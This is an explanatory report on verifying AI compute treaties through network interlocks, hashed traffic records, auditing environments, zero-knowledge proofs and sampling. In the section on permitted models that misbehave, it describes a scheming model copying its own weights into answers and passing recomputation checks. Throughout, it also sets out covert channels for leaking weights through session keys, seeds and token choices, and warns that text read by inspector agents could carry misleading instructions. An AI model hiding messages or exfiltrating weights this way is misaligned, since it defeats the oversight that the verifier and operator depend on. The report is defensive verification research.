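An interlock behind the gateway records hashes of readable text, even when traffic outside the building is encrypted. It hashes each question after the gateway decrypts it and each answer before the gateway encrypts it. The gateway is outside the monitored area, which is acceptable as long as it has no other connection to the accelerators, because it can then pass on only what has already crossed the interlock. Hashing readable text also makes later checks simpler, since the prover doesn't have to keep encryption keys. The drawback is that the interlock, which the prover doesn't trust, handles customers' messages in readable form.

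It isn't clear how often the interlock needs to sit so far inside. nacicankaya writes that providers usually remove customers' encryption at sites closer to the customers, so the traffic is often readable by the time it reaches the data centre. But Cankaya and colleagues expect traffic to be encrypted at the building's outer router, because modern operators encrypt what they send between their own sites. The answer probably varies by company, and it matters because a tap on the outermost cable could record readable text only if the traffic arrives unencrypted.

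Some data centres keep traffic encrypted all the way to the server, so the interlock hashes the ciphertext. The interlock in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* is designed from the start to record commitments of encrypted traffic. The prover keeps the readable records and the session keys, which are temporary keys that protect each connection. If the verifier picks a hash, the prover gives the keys to the checking facility, which decrypts and examines the traffic. By then the session is over, so the keys no longer protect a live connection.

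This way, the recording device never handles readable text, and the verifier can't discover an answer by hashing likely guesses, because it would also have to guess the key. But the prover has to keep every key as carefully as the data. If it loses one, it can no longer explain the traffic encrypted with that key, even if it still has the text.

### Keys that carry messages

If the machines behind the interlock choose their own session keys, they can leak a stolen file by encrypting it and using pieces of the result as keys. Encrypted data looks random, so these pieces would look like ordinary keys. An accomplice posing as a customer needs the session key to read the answer, and so receives another piece of the file with each new session. The later check would find nothing wrong, because the decrypted answer would be exactly what the declared model produced.

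This channel could be large. nacicankaya assumes 10,000 requests per second for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If every request opened a new session with an accomplice, using a freely chosen 256-bit key, the keys would carry 2.56 million bits per second, enough to leak a 500-gigabyte set of weights in about 18 days.

A fixed rule for generating keys would close the channel, but anyone who knew the rule might be able to predict the keys and read the customers' traffic. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the prover and the verifier generate the keys together, so that neither can choose them. The verifier's device would then also know the keys, which makes it more important that the device can send out only what the prover has checked.

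### Enclaves that hide the keys

The ciphertext method assumes that the operator has the keys, but some chips are designed to keep the keys from the operator. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes trusted execution environments, or secure enclaves. These are isolated areas of a chip for private work, and sensitive data stays encrypted outside them. A customer can use an enclave to process data on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner see the data.

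If an enclave creates a session key and erases it afterwards, neither the operator nor the chip's manufacturer can recover it. The verifier then has a hash of ciphertext that nobody can decrypt. The prover can't show that the message was harmless, even if it was.

nacicankaya considers several ways around this. The operator could leave the links with taps unencrypted, which gives up some of the enclave's protection. The tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passes, but that would be more complex and probably slower. Or the compliance check could run inside the enclave, in which case both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Rival states may not accept that.

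nacicankaya also argues that an interlock can replace part of what the enclave offers, because a record of everything that leaves the building would expose an operator who exported customers' data. That is weaker protection. An enclave is meant to stop the operator from reading the data at all, while an interlock helps to catch some kinds of theft afterwards and does nothing about employees who read the data inside the building.

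The conflict was still limited in April 2026, when nacicankaya wrote that most frontier AI ran on unencrypted internal networks and that accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between chips. NVIDIA was moving towards enclaves that span processors and the links between them, but he expected that fast encrypted links across a whole system would require its Rubin chips or a later generation. An agreement that relied on later decryption would have to settle the question before such systems became common.

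### How much the prover has to store

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens per year in total. If each token travels in its own frame and each frame gets a 32-byte hash, the hashes take up about 200 petabytes per year. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) At 200 bytes per token, the readable data takes up about 1,260 petabytes per year.

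A 28-terabyte disk cost about €500 in early 2026. The readable data would fill 45,000 of them, which would cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, but it covers only bare disks and a single copy. Disks for the hashes would cost about €3.6 million more.

For chatbot traffic, these figures are an upper bound because they assume that every GPU runs at full speed all year and that no data is compressed. Storing one hash for every 150 frames would reduce the hashes to about 1.3 petabytes. The blocks around the tokens are highly repetitive. If the prover could rebuild them exactly and stored only a three-byte number for each token, the readable data would shrink to about 19 petabytes.

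Other traffic could raise the total. nacicankaya tests his cost estimate for the taps by allowing for traffic at the edge 100 times larger than chatbot traffic alone. The taps remain cheap, but storage may not. Storing a hundred times the upper bound would take €2.25 billion of disks for each year of records. Judging by Epoch AI's estimate of $9.3 billion for the 200,000 GPUs of Colossus 1, that is around half the cost of a data centre this size. The prover could save a lot by storing repeated files only once, though how much depends on the mix of traffic.

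People may object more to keeping the data than to the cost of storing it. Baker and colleagues warn that storing users' data for later checks raises confidentiality concerns, but think these can be reduced in several ways. According to nacicankaya, most AI providers that promise privacy keep no logs and erase data immediately, while an interlock requires the opposite. Laws on how long companies may keep data also vary.

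The verifier could choose its samples within a few weeks and let the prover delete everything else. But early deletion would remove a deterrent that the *System overview* relies on, which is that better software might later find evidence of cheating in old records.

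## How is a record checked without exposing the operator's secrets?

The verifier starts a check by picking one of its stored hashes at random and sending the choice into the prover's building over a one-way link. The hash already fixes what the data must be, so the prover can't substitute other data after learning which part the verifier chose.

The *System overview* describes the rest of the procedure. The prover looks up the hash in its manifest and loads the matching traffic into an auditing environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the building. It also supplies the settings of the original computation, including the exact weights, the type of accelerator, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The auditing environment hashes the traffic and compares the result with the recorded hash. If they match, it reassembles the packets into a question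 and an answer, runs the declared model on the question, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then screens the exchange against the agreement's rules, checking whether the computation was inference or training, whether the model is on the permitted list, and whether someone used the model for a forbidden purpose.

If nothing is wrong, the environment sends out only the hash that the verifier asked about, as confirmation. If it finds a violation, it can report the hashes of the suspicious data, but the data itself stays inside.

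### What a failed check means

If the prover can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, it fails the challenge. This is harsh on an honest operator whose disk breaks, so provers need to keep backups. But a softer rule would let a cheater delete any incriminating record and claim to have lost it.

If the data matches the hash but the recomputation gives a different answer, the prover may have declared the wrong settings, a component may have malfunctioned, or another model may have written the answer. The *System overview* calls for an investigation in this case but doesn't presume guilt.

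The computers in the auditing environment can also disagree, in which case no verdict leaves the environment and both sides investigate. The prover may have done nothing wrong, since one of the computers belongs to the verifier and could cause a fault on purpose. Each deliberate fault can leak one bit to the verifier, who sees that a verdict is missing. If the verifier's computer can choose which one of a day's 3,000 checks to spoil, the choice can convey almost 12 bits. At one fault a day, that is enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about three weeks. The *System overview* therefore calls for the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

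### Whose computers repeat the computation?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running workloads in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. Rival states would find it hard to build such a data centre. The *System overview* notes that researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* names three approaches that don't require either side to trust the other's hardware.

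One way to check a record is for the prover to redo the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The prover can then load its weights and its customers' text into its own computers. The verifier doesn't have to trust those computers, but it has to trust the enclosure to stop anyone outside from sending in the expected answer. The *System overview* adds a useful precaution, giving the computers the inputs but not the recorded answer, so that they can't pass by copying it. The prover's main risk is that the enclosure could contain sensors that pick up radio emissions or changes in power use.

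The verifier also needs to know which program the prover's computer ran, since a forbidden model can reproduce its own answers too. The verifier could require proof that the computer loaded the declared weights and held no others. It could also test whether the work splits into separate pieces, which wouldn't require reading the code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference can be split this way, while frontier training can't. Roughly, a fixed model can reproduce any single answer from a small input and a modest amount of computation, while a long training run needs far more of both. This test would show that the work was not frontier training, but it wouldn't show which model answered a question.

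The second approach reverses the roles, so the verifier recomputes on its own computers inside an enclosure that the prover controls. The verifier can trust the result as long as the prover hasn't tampered with those computers. The prover takes a bigger risk, because a rival's computer holds its weights and its customers' messages in readable form. It relies on the enclosure to let out only the verdict, and it can't let the computer leave until someone has destroyed or reliably erased the memory. A leak of a few hundred bits per second from the main cluster might be tolerable, but the *System overview* warns that even a few bits from this computer could matter. But the auditing environment may fill only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

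The remaining approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a stated computation on secret values gives a stated result and reveals nothing else about those values. The prover can use one to show that the declared model produced the recorded answer without revealing the weights. The verifier's devices never handle the prover's data. Both sides rely on mathematics and on the software that creates and checks the proofs, and an error in that software could let a false statement pass. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because the structure of the proof depends on it.

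The main plan in the *System overview* combines the two kinds of enclosure, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature. Its auditing environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each with different suppliers and software. Optical splitters send every input to all the clusters, and a verdict is released only if they agree. A prover would therefore have to corrupt the verifier's cluster, and probably the third party's as well, to pass off a false record, while a verifier trying to steal data would have to get it past the check that the clusters agree.

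One precedent is CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads. It analyses the radiation from a warhead and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no, because the full measurement would reveal the design. Running a frontier model is much more complex than reading a detector, so the draft proposes a small, simple device that sends the heavy computation to ordinary accelerators, which nobody needs to trust, and compares the results itself.

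Even a truthful verdict can leak information. A verifier that wrote the screening program could make it report a violation whenever a text mentioned a certain project. The draft mentions having both parties sign the code before it runs, so the prover could refuse such a program. It leaves open whether each data centre should have its own auditing environment or several should share one. Sharing leaves fewer places to guard, but secret data has to travel to the shared environment.

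### How many checks are enough?

The sampling formula given earlier takes one step to derive. If a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false, *n* independently chosen records are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A verifier who has found nothing wrong can use the formula to calculate how much cheating the result rules out. For 95% confidence, the verifier sets (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*. So 100 clean checks rule out a false share above about 3%, 1,000 above about 0.3%, and 3,000 above about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the prover had falsified more than this share, the checks would have caught it at least 95% of the time.

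If a check recognises only half of the false records, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

These results limit only the share of false records, so their number can still be large. In the *System overview*'s example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests per day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million.

Whether 17 million is too many depends on what the prover wants to send. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, an average answer in this example has about 2,000 tokens. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a token can carry at most about 17 bits, so an answer made entirely of hidden data would hold roughly 4.3 kilobytes. A 500-gigabyte set of weights would fill about 116 million such answers. With 3,000 checks per day, the verifier checks one request in 5.7 million and would expect to check about 20 of these answers. The chance of missing them all is less than one in 100 million, and sending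 the answers more slowly wouldn't help the prover as long as the checks continued at the same rate. But 1,000 false answers, which could hold about 4 megabytes, would have a 99.98% chance of escaping detection.

### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

The *System overview* bases its estimates on zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. One A100, an older NVIDIA chip, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, a GPU can produce about 108 proofs per day. According to the draft, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, could produce about 11,000. By its calculation, a day without a failed proof would then rule out the possibility that more than 0.028% of records were false.

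The draft assumes that each proof takes only ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, because zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training, found a similar pattern. Its proving time for a 512-token challenge grew 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, while the number of parameters grew 104-fold. However, the largest model it tested also had only 13 billion parameters.

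The computation needed for proofs fell sharply during 2026. In May, researchers thought real-time proofs for frontier models were plausible in the coming years, according to FAR.AI's report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that uses one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. That is 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself takes, and it costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable. On one H100, FlashProve can prove about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*,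 gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times the original computation.

The last column below is calculated from these speeds. The systems used different GPUs and prove somewhat different statements, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model | Tokens per proof | Time per proof on one GPU | Hides the weights | GPU time for 3,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | Yes | 28 days |
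| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | No | 3.2 days |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 16 billion active | 1,024 | about 9 s, in batches of 24 | Yes | 8 hours |

At these speeds, proving time is no longer a good reason to rule out zero-knowledge proofs for sampled inference, but other difficulties remain. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which would take about a week at 3,000 proofs per day. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one set of commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes this limit by adding fresh random values to every proof.

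FlashProve is also limited in what it checks. By default, a proof covers one token and confirms that it was the model's most likely choice after the preceding text. The sampling rule works equally well for single tokens. However, chatbots often choose at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. An optional setting checks every token in an answer, but against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole answer, including random choices made from an agreed seed, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

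Both systems also prove the output of a slightly different model from the one most companies serve. Proofs work with whole numbers, while accelerators normally use floating-point numbers and round them as they go. Sable's whole-number version of one model picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a company served the original model, many honest answers would fail a proof based on the whole-number version. The company would have to serve the whole-number version instead, or the verifier would have to accept some mismatches, which would leave room for hidden messages. Serving the whole-number version may be acceptable, because in Solberg's tests of two newer models it scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on both standard benchmarks used.

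Sable and FlashProve were built mainly for a customer who already has the question and the answer, but a treaty verifier must see neither. For an interlock, the proof would also have to keep this text secret and show that it matches the recorded hash. Proving the hash should add little time. By Solberg's figures, the main part of proving a BLAKE3 hash of 30 kilobytes would take one to two milliseconds.

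Proofs can be made faster by accepting less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate results of a computation, then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. A single check is more likely to miss a false result, but Anchuri and colleagues consider this acceptable where checks are frequent and cheaters face penalties. The method is therefore well suited to checking a covert adversary. However, the checker sees the revealed values, so rival states would need to decide whether those values give away too much.

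### Proving a training run

Training is harder to prove because it is a very long chain of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this estimate applies to existing methods. They propose a different method, which proves randomly chosen parts of the training run and ties them to network tap recordings.

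Before training starts, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. At every step, its accelerators hash six intermediate tensors in each layer, while the auditor's taps hash the traffic between servers. Without the taps, all the evidence would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The auditor waits until the developer can no longer change the record before revealing which parts it will check.

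To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the weights from the chosen step, repeats the step on its own accelerators, and gives the results to a program that generates the proof. The program confirms that the results match the published hashes, then checks the arithmetic at random positions without repeating the training step. It can check the same floating-point numbers that the accelerators used, which avoids the mismatch in the inference systems.

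Peigné and colleagues estimate that the developer would pay an extra $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run. Most of this is for making the accelerators give exactly repeatable results, which they say slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The estimate for a frontier model is an extrapolation and excludes the cost of generating the proofs.

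The developer also has to keep old weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. That is little for a cluster that trains such a model, but if a step takes ten seconds, 100 steps cover only 17 minutes. To answer challenges about earlier steps, the developer must store far more, or save occasional checkpoints and rerun the training from them.

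Peigné and colleagues think a deployable prototype would take about 36 months. Their design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres or traffic between accelerators in the same server. It also leaves out models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The researchers acknowledge that both are increasingly important for frontier models, so the design could miss a large part of how developers train such models even if it works as intended.

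### Telling a fault from cheating

Sampling deters a covert adversary only if a failed check is good evidence of cheating. Cankaya and colleagues cite results for a recomputation test with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. If honest records failed at that rate, 3,000 checks per day would produce about 110 false alarms per year.

One reader of the *System overview* argued that a cheater would exploit these false alarms by keeping its violations rare enough to look like ordinary errors. The reader added that this is a technical problem as well as a political one, because the false-alarm rate limits what any investigation can establish.

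Counting failures over time helps to some extent. Over a month of 3,000 checks a day, an honest prover with the same error rate would have about nine failures. If the prover also falsified one record in 10,000, it would have about 18, which an honest prover would reach in only about one month in 200. But falsifying one record in 100,000 would add only about one failure per month, which nobody could distinguish from chance. In the example fleet, that rate of falsification would produce 170,000 false answers per day. The count is also useful only if both sides know the normal error rate, which a prover could inflate by running unreliable hardware during the test period.

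Repeating a failed check is another way to find the cause. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the auditing environment, the second attempt will probably succeed. But if it flipped a bit in the prover's server while the server was answering the customer, the error is in the recorded answer, and the check will fail every time, just as it would for a falsified answer. The prover may have a log of hardware faults from that day, but the auditor can't simply trust it, because the prover wrote it.

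More exact recomputation would remove many false alarms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports work by Cankaya showing that an auditor who knows the original settings can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware. Rounding differences would no longer cause failed checks, so a mismatch would point to a fault, a wrong setting or cheating.

Exact recomputation doesn't show whether a use was permitted. The *System overview* would give this job to "inspector agents", AI systems that read an exchange and judge its purpose. Comparing a model with a list of permitted ones gives a clear answer, but an inspector agent will sometimes mistake a chemistry lesson for a weapons project. The text it reads could also contain instructions meant to mislead it. Another reader expected so many false alarms that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore them. An agreement that limited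 only which models may run would avoid this problem but leave permitted models open to misuse.

The draft does not specify how an agreed investigation would distinguish technical error from malice. If the only evidence is a single wrong answer, there may be no procedure that can always tell the two apart.

### When a permitted model misbehaves

Recomputation shows that the declared model produced the recorded output, but it may miss a leak by the model itself. Suppose a permitted model works as an agent with access to files on its server, and it copies part of its own weights into an answer. If the auditing environment repeats the session with the same files, the model will produce the same answer, so the recomputation will find nothing wrong. The output contains no unexplained information in the sense used earlier, even though it contains stolen weights.

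A reader raised the general form of this objection in the discussion of the *System overview*. The reader wrote that the draft considers only dishonest people and governments, while a scheming model could do harm through permitted channels and leave a valid record. Deterrence may not work on it either, because a model might not care what happens after it is caught. Nobody in the discussion answered this.

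Parts of the design could still help. An inspector agent might notice weights in an answer, or a request that no customer made. The operator could also keep the weights out of reach of the agent's tools. If someone discovers the harm later, the stored record would show exactly what the model received and sent. But a model could disguise its message as ordinary text, and the draft lists detecting such hidden behaviour as an open research question.

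## How much can be hidden in a model's own outputs?

An interlock can overwrite a random number in a packet header because nobody needs that particular number, but it can't overwrite a chatbot's answer, which the customer is paying for. After "The weather today is", a model might write "sunny", "mild" or "rather", and none of them would seem odd to a reader. A prover who controls that choice can use it to convey information, and a large cluster makes hundreds of millions of such choices per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect this channel to exceed all the others left in the cleaned traffic by orders of magnitude until someone finds a way to reproduce outputs exactly.

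Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem showing that, if ordinary cryptography works at all, hidden messages can exist that no practical test can tell from honest text. Since looking for suspicious text is therefore not enough, they limit how many different answers the prover could send without failing the check. This caps the number of hidden bits, however cleverly the prover encodes them.

### Counting the bits

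A language model gives every possible token a score, and the software picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A fixed procedure generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. In the most common method, the software adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the model, the preceding text and the seed can repeat the draw, so it expects one particular token instead of any plausible one.

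The prover must not be free to choose the seed, because that would let it choose the text. A free choice of a 64-bit seed could convey up to 64 bits per answer. At 17 billion answers per day, the figure used earlier for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, that is about 12.6 million bits per second. An agreed rule for generating seeds would prevent this.

The measure of unexplained information introduced earlier, −log₂ *p* bits for a token that the recomputation predicts with probability *p*, also gives a firm limit on the information hidden in a whole answer. Suppose the verifier accepts only answers to which it assigns a probability of at least 2^−*k*. Probabilities add up to 1, so there can be at most 2^*k* such answers, and choosing one of them conveys at most *k* bits. Rinberg and colleagues' most general bound uses this argument and holds even if the recipient knows the seed.

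As an example, take a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a checker that expects a match at 99% of positions but tolerates any other token at the remaining 1%. A matching token has a probability of 0.99 and leaves about 0.015 bits unexplained. A deviating token could be any of 149,999 others, so its probability is 0.01/149,999, which leaves about 23.8 bits. The average is

0.99 × 0.015 + 0.01 × 23.8 ≈ 0.25 bits per token.

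A completely free choice would carry 17.2 bits, so this checker removes more than 98% of the capacity. Nearly all of the remaining capacity comes from the rare deviations. If the checker allowed only one alternative at each position, the average would fall to about 0.08 bits.

### How closely honest answers match

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an honest recomputation produces the same token. The tests used three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and 2,000 prompts, and varied the type of GPU, the software and the number of GPUs sharing the work. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidate tokens.

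Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it again, because the verifier can feed the finished answer into the model and get the scores for every position in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the model can process three to ten times as many tokens per second this way as it can when generating them one by one.

Without the seed, a verifier can still measure how plausible the declared model finds the text on average, but Karvonen and colleagues easily fooled this test. They ran a compressed version of a model and adjusted its temperature, the setting that controls how often unlikely tokens appear, until the average was right. The plausibility test then did little better than guessing, while the test with the seed still worked. Comparing the model's internal values doesn't catch hidden messages either, because the declared model produces genuine internal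 values for any text it is fed, including text it would never have written.

Rinberg and colleagues used this near-agreement to set a limit, in bits, on how much can be hidden. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, their detector estimates the probability that an honest computation with the same seed would have picked it, allowing for small errors in the scores. A sufficiently likely token is "safe" and counts as log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens that would have passed at that position. An unlikely token that is still among the model's highest-scoring ones is "suspicious" and counts as three bits if the cutoff is the top eight. Any other token is "dangerous" and counts as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

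For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, this limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the capacity of an unchecked channel. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower rate. The detector classifies single tokens, so if the rate is per token, even one in 10,000 means that about 18% of honest 2,000-token answers contain a false alarm. A single flagged token would then be very weak evidence of cheating, and the verifier would have to look for patterns across many answers.

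The limit assumes that every accepted choice carries as much information as possible, which favors the attacker. A tighter limit applies if the receiver doesn't know the seed and some further assumptions hold, including that the compromised server has too little time to search through many possible answers. With two candidates at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, that limit is about 0.02 bits per token.

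But the measurements come from ordinary conversations, and an attacker who also controls the prompts could look for prompts that leave more positions undecided. Rinberg and colleagues say it is an open question how much this would raise the limit. They also tested only standard generation, not the increasingly common speed-up in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check.

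### From half a percent to 40 megabits per second

Even a small share of a large volume of output can hide a lot of data. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model and an inference service whose text could carry about one terabyte per day. Without checks, an attacker could extract the weights in a day. If checks limited the hidden data to 0.5% of that capacity, extraction would take more than 200 days, long enough for a company to notice or for the model to become outdated.

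Cankaya and colleagues apply the same 0.5% to a much larger cluster. A free choice of token carries about 17 bits, so 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the cluster produces 400 million tokens per second. The hidden channel then carries 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a terabyte in about 2.3 days. The detector is no worse than before, but at 17 bits per token this cluster's text could carry about 73 terabytes per day instead of one.

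Extra sampling works well against falsified records, but it doesn't help here. The bits are hidden within differences that the verifier has agreed to tolerate, so every one of these answers would pass its check.

The estimate is a worst case because it assumes that every GPU serves customers at full speed and that the prover controls every answer. A treaty violator would have trouble keeping every GPU serving customers while training a forbidden model, because the training would occupy some of them. A thief who only wants the weights already on the servers doesn't have that problem. The estimate is so far above what a verifier could accept that a more realistic level of use wouldn't change the conclusion. At a tenth of the rate, a terabyte would still leave in just over three weeks.

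### Why the same computation gives different answers

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, and the result of a long addition depends on when the rounding happens. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s together first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

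A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once by splitting them into groups. The software often chooses the grouping based on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, which changes from moment to moment with customer demand. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the answer, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

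Embedding models convert a text into a list of numbers, and recent measurements show that these numbers usually change only slightly with the batch. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), changing the batch size altered the numbers by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, but one 8-bit method's results changed by up to 0.03, depending on which other texts were in the batch. The small AI chip in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) gave exactly the same numbers at every batch size. The variation thus comes from particular hardware and software, and engineers can choose to avoid it.

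### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent noise isn't random. He ran language models on NVIDIA GPUs with two widely used, unmodified software packages. Repeated runs matched in every bit of the values he compared when he kept the GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size the same. Results also matched between two GPUs of the same type from different hosting companies. They often changed with the number of other requests in the batch, but never with the content of those requests.

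The one exception was the atomic addition, an instruction that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. In these tests it appeared only in some software for models with heavily compressed weights. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results for this reason. Qwen3 8B also varied with one piece of software but not with another, so an agreement could require software that avoids the variation.

If the verifier can reproduce every bit, it needs to accept only one token at each position, so the choice of token can hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The verifier may not need the same GPUs to do this. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. He tested it on one attention block (the part that relates each token to those before it) of a 4-billion-parameter model, and it matched all 71 million values compared. He also tested a full pass through the model.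 For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, he estimates that checking 3,200 requests per day, each with about 6,000 tokens including the prompt, would take about three large server processors for the arithmetic alone. Imitating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as many.

The alternative is to serve the model with software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published such software for its V4 models and reported minimal overhead. Cankaya and colleagues take this as evidence that large commercial services can run this way.

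However, software that makes outputs independent of batch size removes evidence that would be useful for verifying a treaty. When outputs vary with batch size, recomputing them can confirm how many requests the GPU was processing, including any that the prover didn't declare. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use software whose rounding reveals the facts the verifier cares about.

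### Is this too much to ask of an operator?

Karvonen and colleagues agree that a simple test for equality is enough if the model, software and GPU are all fixed. But they point out that real services often use several types of GPU, different software and custom code. A company that had to freeze all of this for inspections would lose the freedom to improve its service. They therefore expect verifiers will still need statistical tests that tolerate small differences.

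Cankaya replies that the operator only has to record what it used, not keep it fixed. The weights, GPU type, software versions and division of work seldom change while a service is running. The batch size changes, but recording it takes only one whole number each time the model runs. If the server reads new prompts and writes answers in the same run, it must also record which requests were at which stage and how long they were.

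This seems a good solution for the operator, especially since the auditing environment described earlier needs most of the same information. But it moves much of the burden to the verifier, which has to run or imitate every version of the software for as long as old records remain open to inspection. The verifier also can't simply trust the declared batch size, because accepting any number the prover supplied would mean accepting more than one possible answer. It could confirm the number by replaying the whole batch, but then it would have to check many requests to explain one.

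Exact replay also loses some of the saving from reading a finished answer in a single pass. Rounding differs between reading an answer and generating it, so a verifier using the same GPUs would have to repeat the slower, token-by-token computation.

Exact replay has not yet been shown to work for every frontier service. The imitation program covers only models that use all their parameters for every token, while most frontier models use only some. Cankaya got identical outputs from several models of the second kind when he repeated runs on GPUs, and he expects the program to extend to them. On some newer NVIDIA GPUs, texts shorter than about 250 tokens can trigger proprietary code that the program doesn't yet imitate. All the tests used NVIDIA hardware, and none covered training.

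If an operator can't meet these conditions, the operator and the verifier have to negotiate how much tolerance to allow. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the software ignored the scores 1% of the time and picked one of the two leading tokens at random. When they accepted several honest setups on different GPUs as normal, their standard test missed the fault in the 30-billion-parameter model. The same test found the fault when the verifier and the operator used the same GPU type and software. A test that gave more weight to rare, large differences found it even when several setups were accepted. Each extra setup that the verifier accepts as honest can make cheating harder to detect.

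Two proposals would also reduce the server's remaining choice of tokens without exact replay. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens would pass the check, the server should choose among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a device outside the cluster could add a little noise to the scores of about 50 leading tokens and then pick the token itself. This would add only microseconds per token, but nobody has tested whether it removes the hidden bits without making the answers worse.

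### 40 million bits per second or 100?

In the research note on network taps, nacicankaya estimates the hidden bandwidth at about 100 bits per second. This differs from the other estimate by a factor of 400,000, mostly because the two are based on different assumptions about recomputation.

| | Estimate of 40 Mbit/s | Estimate of 100 bit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per second | 400 million | 100 million |
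| Recomputation of the text | Leaves 0.1 bits per token | Explains every token |
| Where the hidden bits remain | In the generated text | In details such as temperatures and precise times |
| Other restrictions | None on the text | Fixed formats, fixed order and fewer status reports |

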